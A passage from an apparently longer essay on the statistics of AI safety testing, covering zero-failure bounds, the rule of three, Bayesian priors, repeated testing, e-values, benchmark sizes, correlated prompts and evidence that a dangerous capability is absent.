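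Conditioning also works here. The tester knows that this run contained no false flags, so she can count only the repetitions without any, and the bound returns to 0.57 percent. A Bayesian gets the same bound directly, because the probability of no false flags is practically the same for every harm rate and cancels. Cousins defends the odd limit, arguing that it seems senseless only to people who read it as a probability for the unknown. He found the idea of conditioning in such cases enlightening, but was disappointed by the result when he tried it on another standard problem.

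### How many of the passed models are unsafe

A regulator also can't work out from a 5 percent error rate alone what share of the models that pass are unsafe. Cousins explains the reason to his students with a detector that recognizes 90 percent of pions, a type of particle, and mistakes 1 percent of other particles for pions. The students can't calculate what fraction of the particles it identifies as pions really are pions unless they know what fraction of the incoming particles were pions.

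Let an unsafe model be one with a harm rate of 1 percent, let safe models never fail, and pass any model that produces 299 clean trials. An unsafe model then passes with probability $0.99^{299}$, which is just under 5 percent. If 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe, about 5 of them pass, along with all 900 safe ones, so about 5 of 905 passes are unsafe. If 900 are unsafe, about 45 of them pass along with 100 safe ones, and 45 of 145 passes, or 31 percent, are unsafe. Both groups faced the same test with the same error rate. In general, if a share π of the models are unsafe and an unsafe model passes with probability β, then:

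$$\text{unsafe share of passes} = \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)}$$

The share of passing models that are unsafe equals 5 percent only when a little over half of all the models tested are unsafe. The share is higher if safe models sometimes fail. A safe model with a harm rate of 0.1 percent passes all 299 trials only 74 percent of the time, which raises the 31 percent share to 38 percent.

The formula is Bayes' theorem, but Neyman could have used it, since 100 in 1,000 and 900 in 1,000 are real frequencies of unsafe models. These frequencies are hard to find out, though. A testing body that examines a thousand models can estimate the frequency from its own results, because 905 passes would imply about 100 unsafe models and 145 passes would imply about 900. This is Robbins's empirical Bayes approach. A company with one new model has no such record, so it must either use a prior or leave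 the question unanswered.

In a 1933 passage that *Tour III Deconstructing the N-P versus Fisher Debates* (2018) reprints with its context, Neyman and Pearson doubted that a test based on probability could by itself give valuable evidence about one particular hypothesis. They looked instead for rules of behaviour that would ensure that "we shall not be too often wrong". Such a rule is of some use to a regulator. She can expect to pass no more than about 50 unsafe models, however many of the 1,000 are unsafe, but if all 1,000 are unsafe, every model she passes is unsafe.

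### What the tester would have done

A confidence level or error rate is calculated over all the results a test could have produced, so it depends on what the tester would have done if the results had been different. Suppose a model gives harmful output to half of the prompts in a difficult set. The developer patches it, and a tester then finds 3 harmful outputs in 12 trials. The null hypothesis is that the patch did nothing, so the rate is still one half. A one-sided p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as favourable to the patch as the one observed.

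If the tester had decided in advance to run 12 trials, the favourable results are those with 3 or fewer harmful outputs:

$$P(\text{3 or fewer in 12}) = \frac{1 + 12 + 66 + 220}{4096} \approx 0.073$$

If she had decided to stop at the third harmful output, the favourable results are those in which she needed 12 or more trials. This happens when the first 11 contain at most 2 harmful outputs:

$$P(\text{2 or fewer in 11}) = \frac{1 + 11 + 55}{2048} \approx 0.033$$

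If she planned to stop at the third harmful output, her 12 outputs are enough to show that the patch helps by the usual 5 percent standard, but the same 12 outputs are not enough if she planned to run 12 trials.

Her plan makes no difference to a Bayesian. The probability of the result is $220\,p^3(1-p)^9$ under the fixed plan and $55\,p^3(1-p)^9$ under the other. The constants cancel when one compares different values of *p*, so the same prior leads to the same posterior under both plans. The likelihood principle is the general claim that all the evidence a result contains about an unknown lies in its likelihood function, so two results with proportional likelihoods give the same evidence about it. Cox separates a weak form of the principle, which applies within one experimental design, from a strong form, which also applies between designs. He notes that most frequentist methods violate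 the strong form, though usually only slightly.

Allan Birnbaum argued in 1962 that frequentists are committed to the likelihood principle anyway. He derived it from two premises that many of them accept. One is that only the experiment performed matters, as in the example of the coin toss that chose an instrument. The other is that one may summarize data by any statistic that keeps all the information about the unknown. Birnbaum later gave up both the principle and his premise about the experiment performed, because he thought them incompatible with controlling error rates. Statisticians and philosophers still dispute whether his derivation works.

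John Pratt told a story that makes the frequentist position look absurd. An engineer measures some voltages, all below 100, and a statistician analyses them. The statistician then learns that the meter can't read above 100 and insists on a new analysis, even though the limit affected none of the readings. He drops the demand when the engineer says he would have used a better meter for higher voltages, but renews it when he learns that the better meter was broken that day.

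The frequentist's answer is that plans do matter when the person running the test wants a particular result.

### Testing until a model passes

A developer has a model with a harm rate of 1 percent, and the standard is again 299 clean trials. The model fails, so the developer draws 299 new prompts and tries again. Each attempt has about a 5 percent chance of passing. The chance of at least one pass is over 50 percent after 14 attempts and 95 percent after 60. Repeating the test until the model passes would eventually pass almost any model, but if the developer publishes only the last run, readers can't distinguish it from a test that was run once.

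Both schools condemn rerunning the test until a run is clean. The frequentist counts every attempt, and an unlimited series has a false certification rate of 100 percent. The Bayesian wants the data from every attempt. Ten runs contain 2,990 trials and, at a harm rate of 1 percent, about 30 harmful outputs, which practically rule out a harm rate of 0.1 percent. If the developer withholds the failed runs and the Bayesian knows it, she must account for the fact that the developer was almost certain to get a clean run eventually, whether the model was safe or unsafe. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the clean run provides almost no evidence of safety. The danger is that a Bayesian who doesn't know about the failed runs will treat the selected run as an ordinary one.

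Stopping early is a less blatant version of this. Suppose a model can pass with no harmful outputs in 299 trials, one in 473, or two in 628. Each rule on its own has a false certification rate of about 5 percent or slightly less. If a developer watches the count and stops as soon as any of the three rules allows a pass, the rate is about 9 percent. With more rules of the same kind and no limit on trials, it climbs towards 100 percent. A Bayesian who sees the complete record makes no adjustment for early stopping, because the stopping point depended only on results she already has.

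Patching is harder to judge, since every checkpoint, or saved version of the model, is a different model. Suppose a developer makes 20 checkpoints, tests each on 299 fresh prompts and releases the first one to pass. If the patches never work and all 20 have a harm rate of 1 percent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes. The usual frequentist correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of attempts. Keeping the overall error rate at 5 percent means allowing each checkpoint's test an error rate of 0.25 percent, which requires 597 clean trials instead of 299.

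Failed tests on other checkpoints change a Bayesian's prior for the checkpoint that passed, but not her likelihood ratio. In a simple case, each checkpoint has the same unknown probability of being safe, she starts with a uniform prior over that probability, and safe models never fail. If the first checkpoint passes, the probability that it is unsafe is about 5 percent. If the first 19 fail and the twentieth passes, the probability that the twentieth is unsafe is about 50 percent, because she has learned that the developer's patches rarely work. In this case, the odds that the passing checkpoint is unsafe are 0.0495 times the number of checkpoints tried. The frequentist's correction limits this same product.

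So the Bayesian also penalizes repeated attempts, and needs an honest count of them as much as the frequentist does. They still disagree about a developer who planned for 20 checkpoints and passed at the first. The frequentist requires 597 trials from that developer because of 19 tests that never took place. The Bayesian ignores those tests, but relies on a prior about how well patches work. Both analyses also assume fresh prompts for each test. If the developer patches the model against the test prompts themselves, a clean run on those prompts no longer means the same thing.

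### Testing for many capabilities at once

Similar arithmetic applies when a tester looks for many dangerous capabilities in a single model. With 50 independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a model that has none of the capabilities sets off at least one alarm 92 percent of the time. Dividing each test's 5 percent by 50 would keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent, but each test would need much stronger evidence to raise an alarm and would miss more of the real capabilities.

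The number of tests affects false certification more for some decisions than for others. If the developer releases the model only when it passes all 50 tests, a model with a dangerous capability is released only if the test for that capability misses it. When each test misses at most 5 percent of the time, the false certification rate is also at most 5 percent, however many other tests there are, so no correction is necessary. But if the developer publishes 50 separate claims that a capability is absent, the chance of at least one false claim grows with the number of capabilities the model has. For a model with ten of them, that chance could be as high as 40 percent.

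A Bayesian accounts for false alarms through the prior probability she gives each capability. If a capability has a prior probability of 1 percent, and its test detects it 95 percent of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when it is absent, an alarm raises the probability to only 16 percent. The number of other tests doesn't affect this figure, though their results can if they change her opinion of what the model can do in general.

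Unplanned searches are the worst case for a frequentist. Someone who reads through thousands of transcripts for anything alarming will find something, and can't count the tests she has run. Pearson and C. Chandra Sekar described the problem in a 1936 paper, which *Tour III Deconstructing the N-P versus Fisher Debates* quotes. They wrote that if one picks the most unfavourable of many features, one should ask how exceptional it is for the worst of them all to look so bad. To avoid the problem, the French mathematician Émile Borel had already recommended choosing the criterion before looking at the data. Neyman, who had attended Borel's lectures in Paris, later credited that advice as an inspiration for the theory of testing he built with Pearson.

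### Tests that stay valid whenever one stops

Frequentists can also protect a test in advance against early stopping. Robbins worked on what he called confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid together as data accumulate. Pace and Salvan (2018) explain that ordinary intervals, recalculated as data come in, eventually contradict one another. They add that researchers seem to have neglected Robbins's highly technical papers for decades. A newer tool, the e-value, is easier to explain because it works like the balance of a betting account.

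The tester opens an imaginary account with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis that the model is dangerous, with a harm rate of at least 1 percent. She designs her bets to pay off if the rate is really 0.1 percent. Each clean trial multiplies the balance by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each harmful output multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or one tenth. If the harm rate is exactly 1 percent, the average multiplier is:

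$$0.99 \times \frac{0.999}{0.99} + 0.01 \times \frac{0.001}{0.01} = 1$$

The bets are then fair, and at any higher harm rate she loses on average. An e-value is any such balance, which can't be negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose she stops betting as soon as the balance reaches $20. If a dangerous model had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever bringing the balance to $20, she would expect to end with more than her original dollar, which is impossible in a fair or losing game. So she can check after every trial and pass the model when the balance reaches $20, and a dangerous model has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, however long she continues.

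The tester needs 332 trials to reach $20 if none produces a harmful output. If one does, she needs about 254 more clean trials. A tester who bets everything on a harm rate of zero needs only 299, as in the fixed test, but a single harmful output permanently leaves her with nothing. Retesting the same model no longer helps a developer, because the losses from failed runs stay in the account.

After 520 clean trials the balance is about $110. The balance is the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio, so the Bayesian divides her prior odds of danger by about 110. The frequentist takes 1/110 as a limit on the error rate. For two fixed hypotheses, both can use the same balance, and neither needs to know when the tester planned to stop.

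Protection against the choice of stopping plan makes the test less sensitive. For 3 harmful outputs in 12 trials and a null rate of one half, the most favourable alternative is a rate of one quarter, which gives an e-value of 4.8 under either plan. That limits the error rate to 21 percent, a much weaker result than the two plans' p-values of 7.3 and 3.3 percent. Testing many patched checkpoints also still requires more evidence for each one. A developer who wants one guarantee for 20 checkpoints can start each checkpoint's betting account with 5 cents, but the account must then grow 400-fold for the checkpoint to pass, which takes 663 clean trials.

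*Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2022) shows that e-values also let a regulator decide how strict to be after she has seen the results. Suppose she passes a model only if its e-value is at least as large as the loss from a false certification, measured in whatever unit she likes. When she wrongly passes a dangerous model, the loss is then no more than the e-value. The expected e-value of a dangerous model is at most 1, so her expected loss on such a model is at most one unit, even if she sets the size of the loss after the test. An e-value of 110 would be enough for an internal release where a mistake causes a loss of 20 units, and still enough if the developer then asks for a public release where the loss would be 100. An ordinary test at the 5 percent level doesn't limit her expected loss in this way, because its guarantee holds only if the tester fixed the level before seeing the data.

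## When testing finds no failures

A model that produces no harmful outputs in 520 trials may still have a harm rate above zero. Statisticians call estimating a rate from zero observed events a zero-numerator problem. The usual textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, fails here because the estimated standard error is also zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the same difficulty in clinical trials, drug surveillance and reliability engineering, where engineers often monitor components that have never failed.

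### The rule of three

The calculation that gave the 95 percent upper confidence bound for 520 clean trials works for any number of trials *n*:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small *p*, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. For 520 trials, the exact bound is 0.574 percent and the rule gives 0.577 percent. The approximation is worse when *n* is small. After ten clean red-team campaigns, the exact bound is 26 percent and the rule gives 30 percent.

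The exact bound is the zero-failure case of a method that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. The bound is one-sided, so the whole 5 percent risk of error is the risk that the true failure rate lies above it. A two-sided 95 percent interval puts half of the risk on each side, which raises the upper limit for 520 trials without a failure to 0.71 percent.

Doctors have used the rule since 1983, when James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it in a medical journal article. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) revisit an example from that article in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. The standard contrast agent in radiology causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167. The rule puts the new agent's risk at no more than 1.8 percent, which is twelve times the known risk of the standard one. If the two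 agents were equally risky, there would still be a 78 percent chance of no reactions in 167 patients. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

The matching lower limit on the failure rate is zero. According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), getting a lower limit above zero takes a very large number of samples when the true failure rate is small. So a test that finds no failures can't show whether harmful output is impossible or only rare.

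Upper bounds also become more pessimistic when one combines several of them, an objection that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises against the rule. Suppose a tester runs 520 clean trials in each of 50 harm categories, and requests are spread evenly over the categories. Averaging the 50 bounds gives an upper bound of 0.57 percent on the overall harm rate. Applying the rule to all 26,000 trials together gives about 0.012 percent.

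### Where the prior decides the bound

A Bayesian with a uniform prior gets the same formula with *n* + 1 in place of *n*, so the credible bound after 520 clean trials is 0.573 percent. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) found that, among the common priors meant to express ignorance, only the uniform prior and Zellner's agree with the rule of three.

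The best-known alternative is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which is highest near 0 and 100 percent. Jeffreys derived it from a rule that gives equivalent priors regardless of the scale used for the unknown quantity. The table also includes the earlier prior that treats every order of magnitude between one in a million and 1 as equally probable, and a much stronger prior, Beta(1, 999).

| 95 percent upper bound | 0 harmful in 520 | 20 harmful in 520 |
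|---|---|---|
| Exact confidence bound | 0.57% | 5.5% |
| Uniform prior | 0.57% | 5.5% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.37% | 5.4% |
| Equal probability per order of magnitude | 0.14% | 5.3% |
| Beta(1, 999) prior | 0.20% | 1.9% |

The first four bounds nearly coincide when testing finds 20 harmful outputs, but when it finds none, the largest is four times the smallest. This is because a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior adds *a* to the count of harmful outputs and *b* to the count of harmless ones. The uniform prior adds one harmful output and the Jeffreys prior adds half of one. Adding half an output to 20 makes little difference, but when testing finds no harmful outputs, the entire count comes from the prior.

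The likelihood shows the same thing. A model with a harm rate of 1 percent would rarely produce 520 clean trials, so a clean result is strong evidence against that rate under any prior. But a model with a rate of one in 10,000 would produce them 95 percent of the time, and one with a rate of one in a billion almost always would. The result therefore barely changes the relative probabilities that the prior gave these two lower rates.

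The Beta(0, 0) prior, which adds nothing to either count, doesn't work when there are no failures. The posterior then has infinite total weight near zero, so no bound exists.

The last row of the table shows that some priors still strongly affect the bound after testing finds failures. Winkler and colleagues used Beta(1, 999) for the error rate of a medical test, which is equivalent to having seen one failure in 1,000 earlier trials. After 20 harmful outputs in 520 trials, this prior gives an upper bound of 1.9 percent, although the observed rate is 3.8 percent. An evaluator who started with this prior should then suspect that it was wrong.

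Winkler and colleagues think that a test with no failures calls for an informative prior. They point out that the uniform and Jeffreys priors put half their probability on rates above 50 percent, though nobody believes that a contrast agent causes reactions that often. For a new contrast agent, they chose a prior whose average equals the old agent's risk and which gives a 95 percent chance that the new risk is less than five times as high. After 167 patients without a reaction, their upper bound on the risk is 0.11 percent, a sixteenth of what the rule of three gives. Most of the difference comes from assuming that the two agents have similar risks, since the bound was already 0.75 percent before any patient received the new agent. The example doesn't show whether anyone can defend such an assumption about an AI model.

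They also warn that an upper bound isn't always the cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 4,300 on the test's false-positive rate. With that rate, the chance that she had the disorder was about 2 percent, while with the mean of their own posterior it was about 5 percent. The upper bound overestimated the false-positive rate and so made the disorder look less likely. An evaluator would make the same mistake by using an upper bound on an AI judge's false-alarm rate to dismiss its first alarm.

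### How often a dangerous model passes

The acceptable model in the running example, with a harm rate of 0.1 percent, passes all 520 trials 59.4 percent of the time. If a stricter limit made that rate unacceptable, the tester would need 2,995 clean trials to hold the probability of false certification below 5 percent. She would need 299 for a harm rate of 1 percent and 29,956 for a rate of 0.01 percent. The number is about 3/*p*, where *p* is the harm rate, so a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many trials.

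Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight widely used test suites. The paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security firm's research group, but its calculations are easy to check because the only thing they take from each suite is its size. Recomputing them for five of the suites gives:

| Suite | Prompts | Upper bound if all clean | Passes at 1% harm rate | Passes at 0.1% | Passes at 0.01% |
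|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to keep false certification below 5 percent when the harm rate is 1 percent, but none is large enough when the rate is 0.1 percent. Kaur concludes that current suites are adequate for common harms and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

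The harm rates in these calculations are assumed, not measured on any model, and some of the suites don't test for harmful output. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that a model should answer, so they measure excessive refusal. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz, and the 2,100 questions are a subset of its Chinese version. A perfect score on either wouldn't measure how often a model produces harmful output. The table therefore shows what a harm test of each size could establish, and its most favourable row uses the size of SafetyBench, which is not a harm test.

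Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the harm rate of one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1 percent harm rate, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model. In Kaur's simulations, the power to detect this reduction is 23 percent with AdvBench and 59 percent with SafetyBench. The standard normal approximation gives 24 and 59 percent, which supports the simulation results.

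Kaur also compares a clean test with one that finds a single harmful output. Suppose the harm rate is either 0.1 or 0.05 percent. A clean run of 520 trials lowers the odds of the higher rate by 23 percent, while one harmful output raises them by 54 percent. If the rate is instead either 1 or 0.5 percent, a clean run lowers the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 14. A single harmful output also lowers them, by a factor of almost 7, because a model with a harm rate of 1 percent would produce about five on average. A clean test is therefore strong evidence when harms are common, but a single failure shifts the odds more than a clean test does when they are rare.

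Larger tests extend this range but don't remove the limit. If *p* is below about one in 72,000, even 100,000 trials without a failure reduce the odds that the harm rate is *p* rather than half of *p* by less than half. Kaur argues that below this limit developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The limit depends on the comparison, and would be one in 144,000 if the alternative were a harm rate of zero.

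### The 1993 papers on ultra-reliable software

Software engineers had earlier reached similar conclusions about aircraft and other safety-critical systems. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, treated a program as having a fixed probability of failing on each input, which leads to the same binomial formula. Their example is a control system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs a second, the program handles 360,000 inputs per flight, so its failure probability per input must be below about 3 in $10^{15}$.

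A system that exactly met this standard would run for an average of $10^{10}$ hours, or more than a million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating the standard with 95 percent confidence would require about three times as much testing, with no failures.

Butler and Finelli also considered fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a curve to an experiment in which removing six bugs had reduced a program's failure probability from 98 percent to under 0.1 percent per input. According to the curve, the program would meet the standard after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Testing would take much less time for a system that receives inputs rarely and can process them quickly. A system that handled one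 input a day and could run a test in a tenth of a second would need about 1.3 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why such strict requirements aren't absurd. At one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Similarly, an AI model that answers ten million prompts a day with a harm rate of one in a million produces about ten harmful responses daily.

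They preferred the Bayesian approach, but found that it still required very long testing. If a system has run for some period without failing, a flat prior over its failure rate gives it a 50 percent chance of running for the same period again without failing. In the running example, a uniform prior and 520 clean trials give a 50 percent chance that the next 520 will also be clean. Someone with a flat prior would therefore need to see a billion hours of operation without failure before believing that a system will probably survive another billion.

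A stronger prior changes the conclusion only if it already assumes most of that conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini looked for priors that would justify a median time to failure of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing. In their two examples, the observer had to believe before testing that the system had a 46 or 50 percent chance of surviving a million hours. They concluded that frequentist and Bayesian results will generally agree to within an order of magnitude unless the prior is extremely strong. That difference is small compared with the gap of several orders of magnitude between the evidence and the requirement.

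In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought that the basic message of their earlier paper still held. They denied having set the universal numerical limit that people often attributed to them, since the limit depends on how much testing someone can do. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but in such tests other doubts become more important, such as whether the program that checks the answers is reliable. The same doubt applies to AI judges. If a judge misses one harmful output in ten at random, the bound after 520 clean trials rises only from 0.57 to 0.64 percent. If it never detects a certain kind of harm, no number of trials can bound the rate of that harm.

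Testing the parts of a system separately can reduce the amount of data needed. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes BMW's safety process for a self-driving system, illustrates this with three sensors that trigger the brakes when at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. With a uniform prior, their estimated failure probabilities are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the combined system misses about one pedestrian in 90,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

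The hundredfold saving requires the failures to be independent. Littlewood and Strigini cited experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, and the versions failed together more often than independence would imply because some inputs were hard for every team. An AI developer who relies on both the model's refusals and a separate filter faces the same problem. If each fails independently on one attack in 1,000, both fail on one in a million. But if a tenth of the attacks that defeat the model also defeat the filter, both fail on one in 10,000.

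### When trials resemble one another

All the bounds so far, Bayesian and frequentist alike, assume independent trials. The standard correction for families of similar prompts is called the design effect:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}$$

Here *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. Suppose a tester wrote the 520 prompts by rewording 20 basic requests 26 times each, and the correlation is 0.1. The design effect is then 3.5, so the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 149 independent ones. If *ρ* were 1, every prompt in a family would give the same result, so the tester would in effect have run 20 trials, and the upper bound would be 13.9 percent.

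Kaur cautions that the correction is an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own harm rate drawn from a beta distribution. For a model with an average harm rate of 1 percent, the chance of a clean run is 0.5 percent with independent trials, 8 percent under the beta-binomial model with these 20 families, and 22 percent under the ordinary formula with 149 trials. The corresponding upper bounds on the harm rate are 0.57, 1.2 and 2.0 percent. The correction is conservative here, but a tester who ignores the families will falsely certify this model about fifteen times as often as she thinks.

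Testers also can't estimate the strength of the correlation, *ρ*, from a run with no failures, because they normally do so by checking whether failures cluster in some families. They have to take *ρ* from tests of other models or assume a pessimistic value.

Trials can also depend on one another because of their order, for example if they are successive turns in one conversation. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which *λ* is the probability that one failure is followed by another. The probability of *n* clean trials is then:

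$$(1-p)\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)\,p}{1-p}\right)^{n-1}$$

If *λ* equals *p*, the trials are independent and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. With a harm rate of 1 percent and *λ* = 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the model has a 59 percent chance of completing 520 trials without a failure. A model with a harm rate of 0.1 percent has about the same chance when the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao warn that assuming independence can make a Bayesian assessment extremely optimistic, and they propose including doubts about independence in a worst-case prior.

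### When users ask something else

The second shared assumption is that the test inputs resemble what the model will receive in use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that any prediction from testing requires this, and noted that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of cases where engineers had chosen representative tests and later confirmed the predictions in real use. But nobody knew how to use tests from one environment to calculate software's reliability in a different one.

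The prompts in public safety benchmarks don't look much like ordinary queries. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This difference is partly intentional, since the benchmarks imitate attackers rather than typical users. Kaur accepts that the prompts could still resemble real attacks, and says that checking would require a large public collection of real adversarial traffic, which doesn't appear to exist.

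A small difference between test prompts and real requests can invalidate a clean result if it affects the inputs on which the model fails. Suppose a model produces harmful output always and only when a request is in a certain obscure format. If that format makes up one in 10,000 test prompts, the model has a 95 percent chance of passing 520 trials. If attackers discover the format after release and it grows to one in 100 requests, the harm rate in use is 1 percent. After 520 passes, both the confidence bound and the credible bound under a uniform prior would have put the harm rate below about 0.57 percent.

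An evaluator can carry a bound over to deployment by assuming a limit on how far the test inputs and deployment inputs differ. If no kind of request is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the harm rate in deployment is at most ten times the test rate, and the 0.57 percent bound becomes 5.7 percent. In the obscure format example, the ratio is 100, which would raise the bound to 57 percent.

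## Concluding that a dangerous capability is absent

Clean trials never bring the upper bound on a harm rate down to zero, so they can't prove that a model lacks a capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that completing a task proves that a system can do it. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the tester may have asked in the wrong way. Developers and regulators still need to conclude that a model can't do certain things, such as help an amateur make a pathogen. For such a conclusion, each trial is usually a whole red-team campaign.

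### Which hypothesis has to be disproved

A frequentist can take as her null hypothesis that the model lacks the capability, and reject it when a campaign succeeds. Or she can take as her null hypothesis that the model has the capability, and reject it only after enough campaigns have failed. The conventional 5 percent limit applies only to the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, so the chance of keeping a false one depends on how much testing the developer does.

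The choice of null hypothesis determines whether the people who suspect a danger have to prove it or the developer has to disprove it. If the null hypothesis is that the model lacks the capability, a developer who runs no testing campaigns will never reject it, so the model passes. It will nearly always pass after one careless campaign too. If the null hypothesis is that the model has the capability, the developer can't release the model without running any campaigns.

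Drug trials usually start from the null hypothesis that the drug does nothing, which puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to sell it. Researchers who copy this design to find out whether an AI model helps people do something dangerous start from the null hypothesis that the model doesn't help. This favors the company selling the model, because the burden of proof now falls on whoever claims that the model does help.

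Testing whether a model has a capability requires a threshold success rate. A model that succeeds once in a billion attempts has the capability in some sense, and no practical number of failed attempts would count against that. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore set a safety threshold, $p_0$, and ask when a tester can conclude that the model's true success rate per trial is below it. If the model fails all *n* trials, the p-value for the null hypothesis that the rate is at least $p_0$ is $(1-p_0)^n$. With a threshold of 10 percent, the tester needs 29 failures in a row to get a p-value below 0.05.

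They also describe a sequential version of the test, which needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. It is based on the sequential probability ratio test, which resembles the e-value test but also has a lower limit, at which the tester stops and holds the model back. Suppose that a success rate of 10 percent is dangerous and a rate of 1 percent is acceptable. A fixed test of 46 trials that allows one success passes the dangerous model 5 percent of the time and holds back the acceptable one 8 percent of the time. In the sequential test, each failed attempt multiplies the likelihood ratio in favor of "acceptable" by 0.99/0.9, or 1.1, and each success divides it by 10. A tester who passes the model when the ratio reaches 20, and holds it back when the ratio falls to 0.08, keeps both error rates at about those levels or lower. A model that never succeeds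 then passes after 32 trials instead of 46, about 30 percent fewer.

When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. For example, suppose a developer claims a success rate below 1 percent because 50 attempts all failed. A model with a rate of exactly 1 percent would fail all 50 about 60 percent of the time. Since 50 failures are the best result the test could have produced, no result could have supported the claim.

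A model can have a dangerous capability even if its success rate is below a threshold. A model that succeeds in 1 percent of attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100, and an attacker can usually try again. Another way of prompting the model might also work much more often. To judge whether the capability is absent, the tester needs to know how often her test campaigns would find it in a model that has it.

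### Neyman on negative findings

Neyman discussed this problem in 1955, in a reply to Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who wanted to measure how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. A test in their example had failed to reject the null hypothesis, and Neyman asked whether this confirmed it. In his answer, which Mayo's *Power and Severity with nonsignificant results* (2026) reproduces, he called it "dangerous" to feel confident in the null hypothesis, because a test with so few observations had only an extremely slim chance of detecting a departure from it. The situation would have been "radically different" if that chance, the test's power, had been above, say, 0.95. Mayo finds the passage surprising because Neyman usually described tests as rules of behaviour, but here he let people form an opinion about a hypothesis after studying the power.

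If a campaign finds the capability half the time in models that have it, a single campaign has a power of only 50 percent, so its failure shows little. Five independent campaigns together have a power of 97 percent. If all five fail, the tester can have some confidence, by Neyman's standard, that the capability is absent.

Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, call it a fallacy of acceptance to treat a lack of evidence against a hypothesis as evidence for it. They propose a stricter condition called severity. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and if the test would very probably have produced a less favorable result had the claim been false. Unlike power, severity depends on the actual result as well as the test plan.

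Suppose a tester gives a model 200 prompts, and her null hypothesis is that its success rate is at most 1 percent. She rejects this if she sees five or more successes, which would happen about 5 percent of the time if the rate were exactly 1 percent. The test's power to detect a rate of 3 percent is 72 percent, well short of Neyman's figure. If she sees four successes, the claim that the rate is below 3 percent passes with a severity of 72 percent, because a model with a 3 percent rate would produce more than four successes 72 percent of the time. If she sees two successes, the severity is 94 percent, and if she sees none, it is 99.8 percent. The power is 72 percent in all three cases, so it equals the severity only when she sees four successes and barely misses the cutoff.

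One minus the severity is the p-value the tester would have got if her null hypothesis had been that the rate is at least 3 percent. Reporting severity therefore amounts to switching the null hypothesis after the test and checking whether the same data would also have met the developer's burden of proof. Mayo and Spanos describe severity as a measure of how well a test has probed a claim, not as the probability that the claim is true.

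### How often the search would have succeeded

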